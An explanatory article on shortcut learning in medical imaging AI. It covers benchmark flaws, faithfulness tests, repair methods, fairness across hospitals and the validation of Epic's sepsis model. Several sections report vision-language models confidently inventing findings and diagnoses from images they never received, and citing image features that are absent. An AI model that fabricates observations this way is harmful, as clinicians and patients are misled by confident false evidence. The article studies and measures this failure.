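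Reordering the answer options had less effect. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 38% to 32% without images and rose from 66% to 71% with them. The percentages imply that the set had 175 questions, so changes this small could be due to chance.

### Diagnoses from images that nobody sent

A model asked about an image it has not received should report that the image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this at Stanford by giving 200 questions without images to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and variants of these models. The questions covered 20 categories and included "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them.

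The invented findings can be detailed and alarming. When asked to check an MRI scan for signs of a stroke, Gemini 3 Pro reported a large bright area on the left side of the brain and diagnosed an acute stroke. When the team asked it 200 times for a diagnosis in each of five fields, it reported diseases far more often overall than normal results. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

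In that experiment, the prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment, so the results apply best to hospital software that adds such a line automatically even when an upload has failed. The models noticed missing images more often in the companies' own chat interfaces, but mentioning an attachment largely removed this advantage. A hospital can reduce the risk by using ordinary software to check that the image file has arrived before sending the question.

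### Whether the models or the benchmarks are at fault

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical, and tested four models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy. This ratio overstates the problem because it includes the accuracy that guessing alone would achieve. On yes/no questions, a model whose score falls from 70% with images to 50% without them keeps 71% of its accuracy, even though it now does no better than guessing.

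Their strongest evidence against a benchmark concerns ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 of the questions and answers. On held-out questions, it outperformed every leading vision-language model and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A top score on ReXVQA is therefore not evidence that a model can read X-rays. But the result doesn't show that the other models ignored the images, since a model can use an image even when the text alone is enough.

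Benchmark developers often screen out such questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this instruction lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy in most categories, compared with asking the question as if the image were there. This screening can therefore miss questions that a model can answer from the text. They suggest that models work differently when they behave as though an image exists. However, they tested only GPT-5.1, and the instruction to guess also included a request to write down its reasons, which may have affected the score.

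B-Clean, a stricter filter, removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 microscopy questions with five options each, it left 240.

| Model | All questions, no image | All questions, with image | Remaining questions, with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
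| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

The scores in the last column are close to the 20% expected from guessing, but they don't show that the models can't interpret microscope images. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions, so the filter would remove about half of a benchmark even if every question required the image. It also tends to remove easy questions, leaving a harder set. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

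Other results show models making considerable use of the image. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven openly available models, including Qwen3-VL and MedGemma-4B, on yes/no questions from three benchmarks.

| Input | Accuracy | Average confidence | Same answer as with the real image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 76% | 87% | 100% |
| No image | 54% | 79% | 60% |
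| Black image | 54% | 79% | 57% |
| Unrelated medical image | 56% | 90% | 62% |

Without the right image, accuracy fell almost to chance. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the models kept about 60% of their answers, but unrelated yes/no answers would also match about half the time. More worryingly, the models were slightly more confident with an unrelated image than with the correct one, so a doctor could not use their confidence to detect that the wrong scan was attached.

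Both the benchmarks and the models therefore have flaws. A system that cannot process images scores highly on ReXVQA, and the models answer confidently when the image is missing or wrong.

Wu and colleagues turned the comparison into a check on individual answers. They ask the same question with no image and with black, noisy and blurred images, and measure how much the probability of the original answer falls. If it hardly falls, they treat the answer as risky. A logistic regression trained on these measurements separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.736, compared with 0.616 for the models' own estimates of whether their answers were true. To keep errors to 10%, a hospital could accept at most 50% of answers with the check and 31% with the models' estimates. The check requires the model's answer probabilities and a training set of questions with known answers.

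### Erasing a finding from the image

Removing the whole image changes everything at once. Gurram instead erased single lesions from colonoscopy images, chest X-rays and other scans, using software that fills the gap with plausible tissue. As a control, the same software made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. The main score is

Evidence Sensitivity Gap = P("absent" or "refer" | lesion erased) − P("absent" or "refer" | control edit)

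"Refer" means handing the case to a clinician. A model that always answers "absent" scores 0, and so does one that reacts to any sign of editing. A perfect model scores 1.

The study, from November 2026, covers much newer models than the Stanford and Microsoft experiments did. Gurram tested nine, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4. They found 83–89% of the real lesions but also reported 41–62% of the erased ones, and scored between 0.269 and 0.470. MedScope-4B, a small model that Gurram trained on edited images, reported 9.6% of the erased lesions and scored 0.758.

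The rates at which models reported erased lesions are high partly because the editing was imperfect. Two trainee physicians, who did not know which images had been edited, reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of images with erased lesions. The software may have left signs of disease that the models were right to report. The colonoscopy results are more reliable, because the physicians' readings of those images suggested that the erasure had worked. The leading models still reported 45% of erased polyps, compared with 1% for MedScope-4B.

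MedScope-4B's results also show that a model can respond well to erased lesions but still be unsafe in other ways. In patients from an outside source, it missed all 48 collapsed lungs. Gurram traced this partly to the first stage of training, which included only four images of the condition. After retraining with more examples, the model found 53 of 100 collapsed lungs in new patients.

### Testing heatmaps with covered patches

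Developers can also draw heatmaps for vision-language models, often from the models' attention weights. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested whether these heatmaps match the parts of a chest X-ray that affect the answer. They examined the original MedGemma-4B and two fine-tuned versions of it, along with LLaVA-RAD, Qwen3-VL-8B and CheXagent, a model specialized for chest X-rays. They used two ordinary X-ray classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, as controls.

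The first test used 637 X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings. The researchers kept the strongest 10% of each attention map and measured how much of it fell inside the box. The original MedGemma scored 0.037 for the correct box, 0.042 for a shifted box and 0.052 for a distant random one, so its maps would not have helped locate the findings.

The second test used 643 X-rays with more precise expert outlines, called masks. No heatmap from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its total weight inside the mask. Both classifiers scored significantly better with the correct maps than with shuffled ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the test works and that the problem is in the vision-language heatmaps.

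The contrast between the classifiers and MedGemma is weaker than this suggests. The classifiers passed the localisation controls, but MedGemma did not fail them completely on these outlines. DenseNet121 placed 20.9% of its weight inside the mask, about the same as the best MedGemma version at 21.4%. The fine-tuned versions of MedGemma also beat shuffled maps on several measures, and one beat them by more than DenseNet121 did on how often the hottest point fell inside the mask.

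The third test measures what affects the answer. The researchers divided each X-ray into a 16 × 16 grid and covered the 256 patches in grey, one at a time. For each patch they calculated

δ = m(original) − m(covered)

where m is the margin by which the model prefers its answer to the alternative. A large positive δ means that the patch supported the answer. They then ranked the patches by attention and by δ and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Qwen3-VL used an 8 × 8 grid to save memory.

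| Model | Correlation | Share of causal importance inside the radiologist's box | Share of attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, original | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma-4B, a few layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

A faithful heatmap would have a clearly positive correlation. The negative correlations are statistically significant but small, and on a second dataset MedGemma's were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. Attention in these models is therefore almost useless for identifying which patches matter, but it is not reliably higher on the unimportant ones either. LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation is not good evidence of a faithful heatmap, because the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time,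 so covering a patch can hardly affect its output.

If a finding such as an enlarged heart spans many patches, covering one may change little because the others still show it. The choice of grey could also affect the result, as it did in the deletion tests on breast MRI, although Sadanandan and Behzadan found no positive correlation with any of the fills they tried. They don't report this correlation for the two classifiers, so the study doesn't show that the classifiers' heatmaps would pass the test.

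CheXagent doesn't make its attention available, so the team compared covering the radiologist's box with covering a random area of the same size. On the first dataset, covering the box reduced the answer margin by 0.038 more than covering the random area, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.025 to 0.100. On the second, the difference was 0.568, or 0.692 with blurring instead of covering. CheXagent's answers therefore depended on the marked finding in the second dataset but not detectably in the first. A hospital would have to repeat the test on its own X-rays to learn which result applies there.

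### Written reasons and stated confidence

The Microsoft team's sixth test examined the models' written reasoning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on the *NEJM* questions and on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, for every model except o4-mini. When the researchers read the reasoning, they found correct answers justified by features that were not in the image. In other cases, a model misread the image at the start and reinforced the mistake in later steps.

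*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured how often a model makes claims about visible features in its reasoning but gives an answer that does not depend on the image. The researchers changed the image and checked whether the answer stayed the same. On VQA-RAD, the baseline model made visual claims in 66% of cases. In 41% of all cases it made such claims and kept its answer, so 62% of the answers with visual claims did not change. On PMC-VQA, another medical benchmark, the corresponding share was 40%.

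An unchanged answer after an image swap isn't always a fault, because two patients can both have normal lungs and "no" may be correct for both. The model's reasoning can provide clearer evidence. In one example from *Beyond Accuracy*, a model trained further on text alone gave the same detailed description of an X-ray after the researchers replaced it with another patient's, so the description cannot have come from reading both images. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) applies a similar measure to claims that persist after the researchers remove the image.

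An evaluator can check a reason the model gives by editing the relevant feature in the image. If the model cites fluid at the base of the left lung, the evaluator erases the fluid, makes a control edit elsewhere and repeats the question. If the model still reports the fluid after a clinician confirms it is gone, the description is wrong. If the description changes but the diagnosis doesn't, the fluid probably wasn't the basis for the diagnosis, although other signs in the image may support the diagnosis.

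A model's stated confidence also needs testing. In RadLE 2.0, a benchmark from Ashoka University in India, models diagnose 200 radiology cases and rate their confidence, with the option to answer "I don't know". Confident correct answers earn the most points, confident errors lose as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists' accuracy, but it did not have the top model score once confidence was counted. Several models, especially openly available ones and those built for medicine, would have scored much higher if they had answered "I don't know" more often.

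## Repairing a model that relies on a shortcut

In an additive model, developers can edit the term that carries a shortcut. A neural network has no such term, so developers have to change its training data, training procedure or output. Most of these repairs require someone to name the shortcut and label it in the training images.

For chest drains, the labels divide the images into two common groups (collapsed lungs with a drain and healthy lungs without one) and two rare groups (collapsed lungs without a drain and healthy lungs with one).

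### Changing the data

Developers can collect more images of the rare combinations, such as collapsed lungs before treatment and recovered lungs with the drain still in place. New patients add information about the disease that adjusting the existing data can't. But collecting these images is slow, and a hospital that scans all its emergency patients on one machine can't supply every combination.

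Developers can rebalance the data by using images from the rare groups more often, as long as each of those groups contains some patients. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 collapsed lungs have a drain and 950 of 1,000 healthy lungs don't. Using each of the 100 exceptions 19 times makes the four groups equal in size. This takes almost no extra effort, but the network may memorise the 50 collapsed lungs without a drain instead of learning what a collapsed lung looks like.

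Cropping or masking removes the artefact, so developers have to know where it is. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) tested cropping with software that outlines the heart on MRI scans. On outside data, the software was more accurate for both patient groups with cropped images than with uncropped ones. The uncropped model showed no significant bias on those data, so the result is evidence that cropping improved accuracy there, but not that it repaired a bias. Cropping can't remove scanner noise that covers the whole image or a drain that lies across the lung.

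Some researchers generate images to fill gaps in the training data, as in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*. A generator trained on the same records as the model may reproduce the association behind the shortcut, so developers should audit its images as they would any other data.

### Changing the training

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all patients, so a small group has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimises the error of the worst group:

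minimise over θ: max over g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | group g]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and ℓ for its error on one image. Suppose one network has an error of 0.1 on the common groups, which make up 95% of the data, and 2.0 on the rare ones, while another has an error of 0.4 on every group. Ordinary training selects the first because its average error is lower, at 0.195. Group DRO selects the second because its highest error on any group is lower.

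Group DRO needs a group label for every training image and some patients in each group. It can fail if a large network memorises the rare group, because the training error then falls without any improvement on new patients. It can also fail if a group has many wrong labels, because that group's error stays high and the group dominates training. On an artificial dataset in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), an ordinary network misclassified nearly all images from the rare groups, and group DRO corrected about half of them.

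Just Train Twice doesn't require shortcut labels for training. Developers train one network, give more weight to the images it got wrong, and train again. This works if most of those images come from patients for whom the shortcut fails, but some may have wrong labels instead. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses an AI agent to supply the supervision, so nobody has to define the shortcut in advance.

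### Teaching from a specialist model

If developers can collect a small set of images without the shortcut, they can train a teacher network on it. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained a teacher on 20% of the data and a student network on the rest, which contained the shortcut. They attached probes at several depths of both networks. They then trained the student to minimize its ordinary error plus a penalty, at each depth, for differences between its probe's predicted probabilities and the teacher's.

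The researchers added artificial shortcuts to chest X-rays and measured the gap in sensitivity between patients who matched the training association and patients who contradicted it. These are the gaps when the shortcut matched the label in 95% of the training data:

| Method | Noise over the whole image | Square in a fixed place | Square in varying places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
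| CutMix (swaps patches between images) | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Group DRO | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Specialist teacher | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary training on clean data | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

CutMix helped with the squares but not with the noise, which remains in every patch. Matching the teacher only at the final output worked much less well than also matching it at intermediate depths. With a fixed square that correlated perfectly with the label, the gap was 0.66 with output matching alone and 0.08 with both.

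The comparison favours the teacher, because the other methods had no clean images and Boland and colleagues did not tune them for these data. The training set was also small, with about 1,460 images per class, of which only about 70 (5%) were exceptions. Assembling the clean set is the difficult step in practice. A teacher trained on images without drains may still have learned to rely on the scanner, and would pass that shortcut on to the student.

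### Removing or separating an attribute

Adversarial removal uses the reversed gradient from Shortcut Testing, but its aim is to leave the attribute unpredictable from the network's internal features. The network minimises

disease error − λ × attribute error

The method needs attribute labels and careful tuning of λ, because the two goals can make training unstable.

Feature disentanglement keeps the attribute but stores it separately. The network produces two sets of features, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the attribute, and minimises

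½ (disease error + attribute error) + λ D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two sets depend on each other. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared three versions of D with adversarial removal and rebalancing. Distance correlation is zero only if the two sets are independent. MINE trains another network to estimate how much information they share. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares their distributions.

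The benchmark used three datasets: handwritten digits with thin or thick lines, chest X-rays with fluid around the lungs as the disease and sex as the confounder, and retinal scans with drusen (deposits under the retina) as the disease and an artificial filter as the confounder. In training, 95% of images matched the association between label and confounder. The researchers tested each network on the original test data, on balanced data, and on data with the association reversed.

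| Method | AUC, X-rays, balanced | AUC, X-rays, reversed | AUC, retina, reversed | Accuracy of recovering sex from z₁ | Training minutes, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversarial removal + rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
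| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% | 23 |
| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% | 1 |

Müller and Berens recommend distance correlation with rebalancing, which did about as well as MINE in far less time. Disentanglement helped more clearly on the retinal scans than on the X-rays, the only dataset with a natural confounder. On the X-rays, rebalancing alone was within 0.01 of the best AUC, so developers who have enough exceptions should try it first.

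The benchmark's MMD penalty is small when z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution, even if they are identical copies and therefore completely dependent. On the digits, line thickness could be predicted from z₁ with 98% accuracy after training with MMD and rebalancing, compared with 80% after ordinary training.

The researchers also varied the strength of the association up to 98%. On the digits, no method helped much until more than 85% of images matched, but the best ones raised the AUC on reversed data by 0.25 to 0.30 at 98%. On the X-rays, several methods helped at 70–85%. All these experiments used one known confounder with two values, so they don't show how well the methods work against several shortcuts at once.

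### Refitting the last layer

If retraining the whole network would take too much computation, developers can freeze it and refit only the last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. In the earlier two-feature example, this would change the score from 3h₁ + h₂ to h₁ + h₂, which no longer depends on the hospital. The method can only recombine existing features, so it fails if the network never learned any signs of the disease. In the *Reproducibility study*, it was generally a weaker correction than group DRO but took less time.

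*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) used XGBoost instead of a weighted sum as the new layer, which reduced differences between demographic groups with a fraction of the computation needed for full retraining.

### Recalibrating to equal prevalence

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) treats a shortcut as a calibration problem. If 75% of training patients with a drain and 25% of those without one have a collapsed lung, a well-calibrated model starts from odds of 3 for the first group and 1/3 for the second. It then multiplies these odds by the strength of the signs in the image.

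To remove the difference, developers convert each group's risks to a common prevalence π*. For a patient with predicted risk r in a group with prevalence π, the new risk is

(π*/π) r / [(π*/π) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π)) (1 − r)]

With π* = 50%, this divides the odds by 3 for patients with a drain and multiplies them by 3 for the others. The following patients are invented.

| Patient | Strength of signs (multiplies the odds) | Risk before | Risk after |
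|---|---|---|---|
| Drain, moderate signs | 2 | 86% | 67% |
| No drain, moderate signs | 2 | 40% | 67% |
| Drain, weak signs | 0.5 | 60% | 33% |
| No drain, strong signs | 4 | 57% | 80% |

The original model ranks the drained patient with weak signs above the untreated patient with strong signs, and recalibration reverses that order. To recalibrate, Kina and Petersen fit a separate calibration curve for each group, weighting the validation patients so that illness is equally common in both.

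They tested this repair on chest X-rays. Before the repair, the network almost perfectly separated collapsed lungs with drains from healthy lungs without them (AUC 0.995). When the healthy lungs had drains and the collapsed lungs did not, the AUC was 0.23. After recalibration, both AUCs were 0.73. The paper says that both rose, but the first fell. The network must have learned some real signs of disease, because otherwise removing the drain's influence would have left an AUC near 0.5.

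Recalibration changes how the two groups rank against each other, but not the order of patients within a group. A hospital that uses the model only on patients without drains would therefore see no change in AUC, and the repair can't help it find untreated patients whom the model ranks badly among other untreated patients. Recalibration can also overcorrect, so that the model does better on patients who contradict the training association than on those who fit it. With MedSigLIP, a large pretrained image model, AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.76 on patients who fit the association and rose from 0.57 to 0.87 on those who contradicted it. Each of these AUCs is based on 25 ill and 25 healthy patients, too few to rank methods whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

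The hospital also has to know whether each new patient has a drain. In the example, getting this wrong would make the odds nine times too high or too low. The corrected risks assume a prevalence of 50%, so the hospital must convert them to its own prevalence before anyone reads them as probabilities.

### Fairness at the training hospital and elsewhere

A repair can succeed on data like the training data and fail at another hospital. Yang and colleagues examined this in 2024 by training 3,456 chest X-ray models on data from Boston and testing them on five other collections. The models covered four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes and six training algorithms.

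Several algorithms worked well on the Boston data. Ordinary models' rates of missing an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Group DRO and adversarial removal could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC. But when identifying X-rays with no abnormal finding, fairer models had lower precision and larger differences in calibration between groups.

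Models with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness was less predictable. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston were less fair on the other data, and in 3 more the relationship was only weakly positive. In a separate example, a model trained in California wrongly cleared ill men and women there at almost the same rate, but in Boston the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

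Yang and colleagues found that adversarial removal gave the smallest average gap on outside data, and that choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information worked better than choosing the one that was fairest in Boston. The reported P values, some below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, appear to come from comparing bootstrap resamples, so they are of little use for judging how large the advantage is.

Later results are mixed. *From Detection to Mitigation* found that combining XGBoost with active learning, which selects the most useful additional images for training, reduced bias on the original data and at another hospital. But *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six strategies on one public collection and found no significant difference in how much AUC varied between groups. No method has yet proved reliable enough for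 a hospital to skip testing a model on its own patients.

### Should a model lose information about age?

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* against requiring a model to hide demographic attributes. A model whose features contain no information about age must give positive results equally often at every age. Suppose 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have a disease. A model that flags 20% of each group misses at least a third of the ill older patients and wrongly flags at least a ninth of the healthy younger ones.

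Developers can relax the requirement so that scores must be unrelated to age only among patients with the same diagnosis. The model may then flag older patients more often, but ill patients of every age must still receive the same distribution of scores. If older patients tend to have more severe disease, the model has to score similar images differently depending on the patient's age.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove more generally that removing an attribute from a model can be both effective and harmless only if the test data follow a different distribution from the training data. An ideally trained model uses an attribute only if it helps predict the label in the training data. If the test data follow the same distribution, the attribute helps there too, so removing it loses useful information.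 The proof does not establish how large this loss is, so it is compatible with Yang's finding that AUC hardly changed.

Jones and colleagues also carried out 660 training runs on X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, using the original datasets and versions with a bias added to one patient group. On the original data, adversarial removal either reduced accuracy or made almost no difference. On the biased versions, it helped when they had altered that group's images and the network could easily recognise the group. It gave little benefit when they had changed how common the disease was or how accurate the labels were. When the group was hard to recognise, removal substantially reduced accuracy for both groups, probably because it also removed signs of the disease.

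Removing an attribute is most justified when, like the scanner, it has no medical meaning and its association with disease will probably change at the next hospital. Removal also requires that the network can separate the attribute from the disease. Petersen and colleagues are right to oppose removing age when it changes the risk or appearance of the disease in the patients the model will be used on. Yang and colleagues accept this for attributes that cause disease, and suggest matching the model's reliance on them to the size of their true effect.

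The two positions can be combined if age affects how common a disease is but not how it looks. Developers can balance the ages of ill and healthy patients in training, so that the network learns only the signs of disease in the image. They can then use the recalibration formula to account for the actual prevalence at each age in the hospital that will use the model. If the disease also looks different in older patients, the network needs enough examples to learn the difference.

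### Checking that the repair worked

Developers should treat the repaired network as a new model and compare it with the original on the same patients.

1. **Repeat the test that exposed the shortcut.** If adding a drain to an image used to raise the log-odds by 1.2, measure the rise again. Use patients who played no part in choosing the repair, because developers who try many settings will find one that passes by chance.
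2. **Compare performance within each group.** A gap can close because the model became worse for the group it used to serve best. Check sensitivity, false alarms and calibration separately, and decide beforehand how much loss is acceptable.
3. **Look for a replacement.** Müller and Berens warn that a network can switch to another shortcut, as Hill's knee X-ray networks did. Rerun the tests for every attribute in the audit, including those the original model ignored. After a repair for chest drains, for example, the network might rely on signs that the patient was X-rayed in bed.
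4. **Test on outside data.** Include at least one hospital where the association is weaker or reversed, since a hospital with the same association can hide a failed repair. Compare the original model there too. If both models lose accuracy by the same amount in every group, the cause may be a difference in equipment or labelling that the repair never addressed.

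## Validating the model in the hospital that will use it

A model that has passed its shortcut tests can still fail in a hospital with different patients, equipment or clinical practices. Hospitals and researchers can check for these failures in four stages, each closer to real use.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | Researchers run the finished model on past records from other hospitals | Whether performance survives a change of patients and equipment | How the model will perform at a hospital outside the study |
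| Local validation | The hospital runs the model on its own past records | Accuracy and calibration on its own patients | Whether the live data match the stored records |
| Silent trial | The model runs on current patients, but staff don't see its output | Accuracy on live data, and the number and timing of alerts | How clinicians will respond |
| Controlled trial | Some clinicians or wards receive the output and others don't | The effect on care and patient outcomes | Whether the effect will last or occur elsewhere |

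The stages of validation a model needs depend on its intended use, according to *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026). A hospital that builds a model only for itself can go straight from local validation to a silent trial. External validation matters more if other hospitals will also use the model.

### Pneumonia detection in three hospital systems

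An older study shows how much a test on pooled data can overstate performance. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. The researchers trained networks on data from Mount Sinai, NIH or both, and kept Indiana for testing. These are the AUCs:

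| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two systems and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, so it was no worse at reading X-rays in Indiana. The AUC for the two systems combined was higher because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the X-ray, gave an AUC of 0.861.

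Another network correctly identified the hospital system for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated inpatient X-rays from emergency department ones without error. The two departments used different makes of scanner, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked at the images. Even a model built for one hospital can therefore learn a shortcut based on the department.

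To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the inflated score, the team built training sets that all had an overall pneumonia rate of 5% but divided the cases differently between the two systems. With equal rates in both systems, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled data and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on pooled data but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

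*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2025) cites a review of deep learning studies with external validation. In that review, most models did worse on outside data, and almost a quarter of studies reported a large drop of more than 0.10.

### A sepsis model that relied on doctors' suspicions

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies medical record software, released a model in 2018 to warn clinicians about sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, which regularly gives each patient a score from 0 to 100.

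Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Patients whom the model flagged and doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics made up only 7% of those with sepsis.

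In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes much of the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and timed its onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when.

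In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered across 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They scored each stay by its highest prediction, but varied which predictions they included.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis patients flagged | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
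| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of stays with sepsis, doctors placed one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

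The drop to 0.47 has other causes too. A simpler model that used no information about doctors' orders also did worse, falling from 0.60 to 0.51, probably because less is known about patients early in their stay. Using each patient's highest score may also have lowered the result, because sepsis patients typically met the criteria after 5 hours, while other patients typically stayed 86 hours and had more time to reach a high score. The study therefore doesn't prove that the model was worse than guessing, but it found no sign that the model could identify sepsis before doctors suspected it.

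### What is known of the revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, at four health systems. Each health system had tuned the sepsis model to its own patients.

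| Measure | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before patients met the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

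The revised model is a clear improvement on the original, which had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. Its AUC also falls only slightly when the researchers count predictions made before clinicians acted. However, the model gives no reliable warning for the excluded patients, who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available.

Clinicians also saw the alerts during the study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis requires both, so the alerts could have helped some patients meet the definition. The rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched models, which suggests that any such effect was small.

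### Silent trials of the revised model

A silent trial avoids this problem because clinicians don't see the predictions, so nobody acts on them. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran one in the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. They retrained the revised model on about 250,000 earlier encounters, then ran it on 198,494 new ones. The AUC was 0.89. At an alert threshold of 9, the model flagged 21% of encounters and caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

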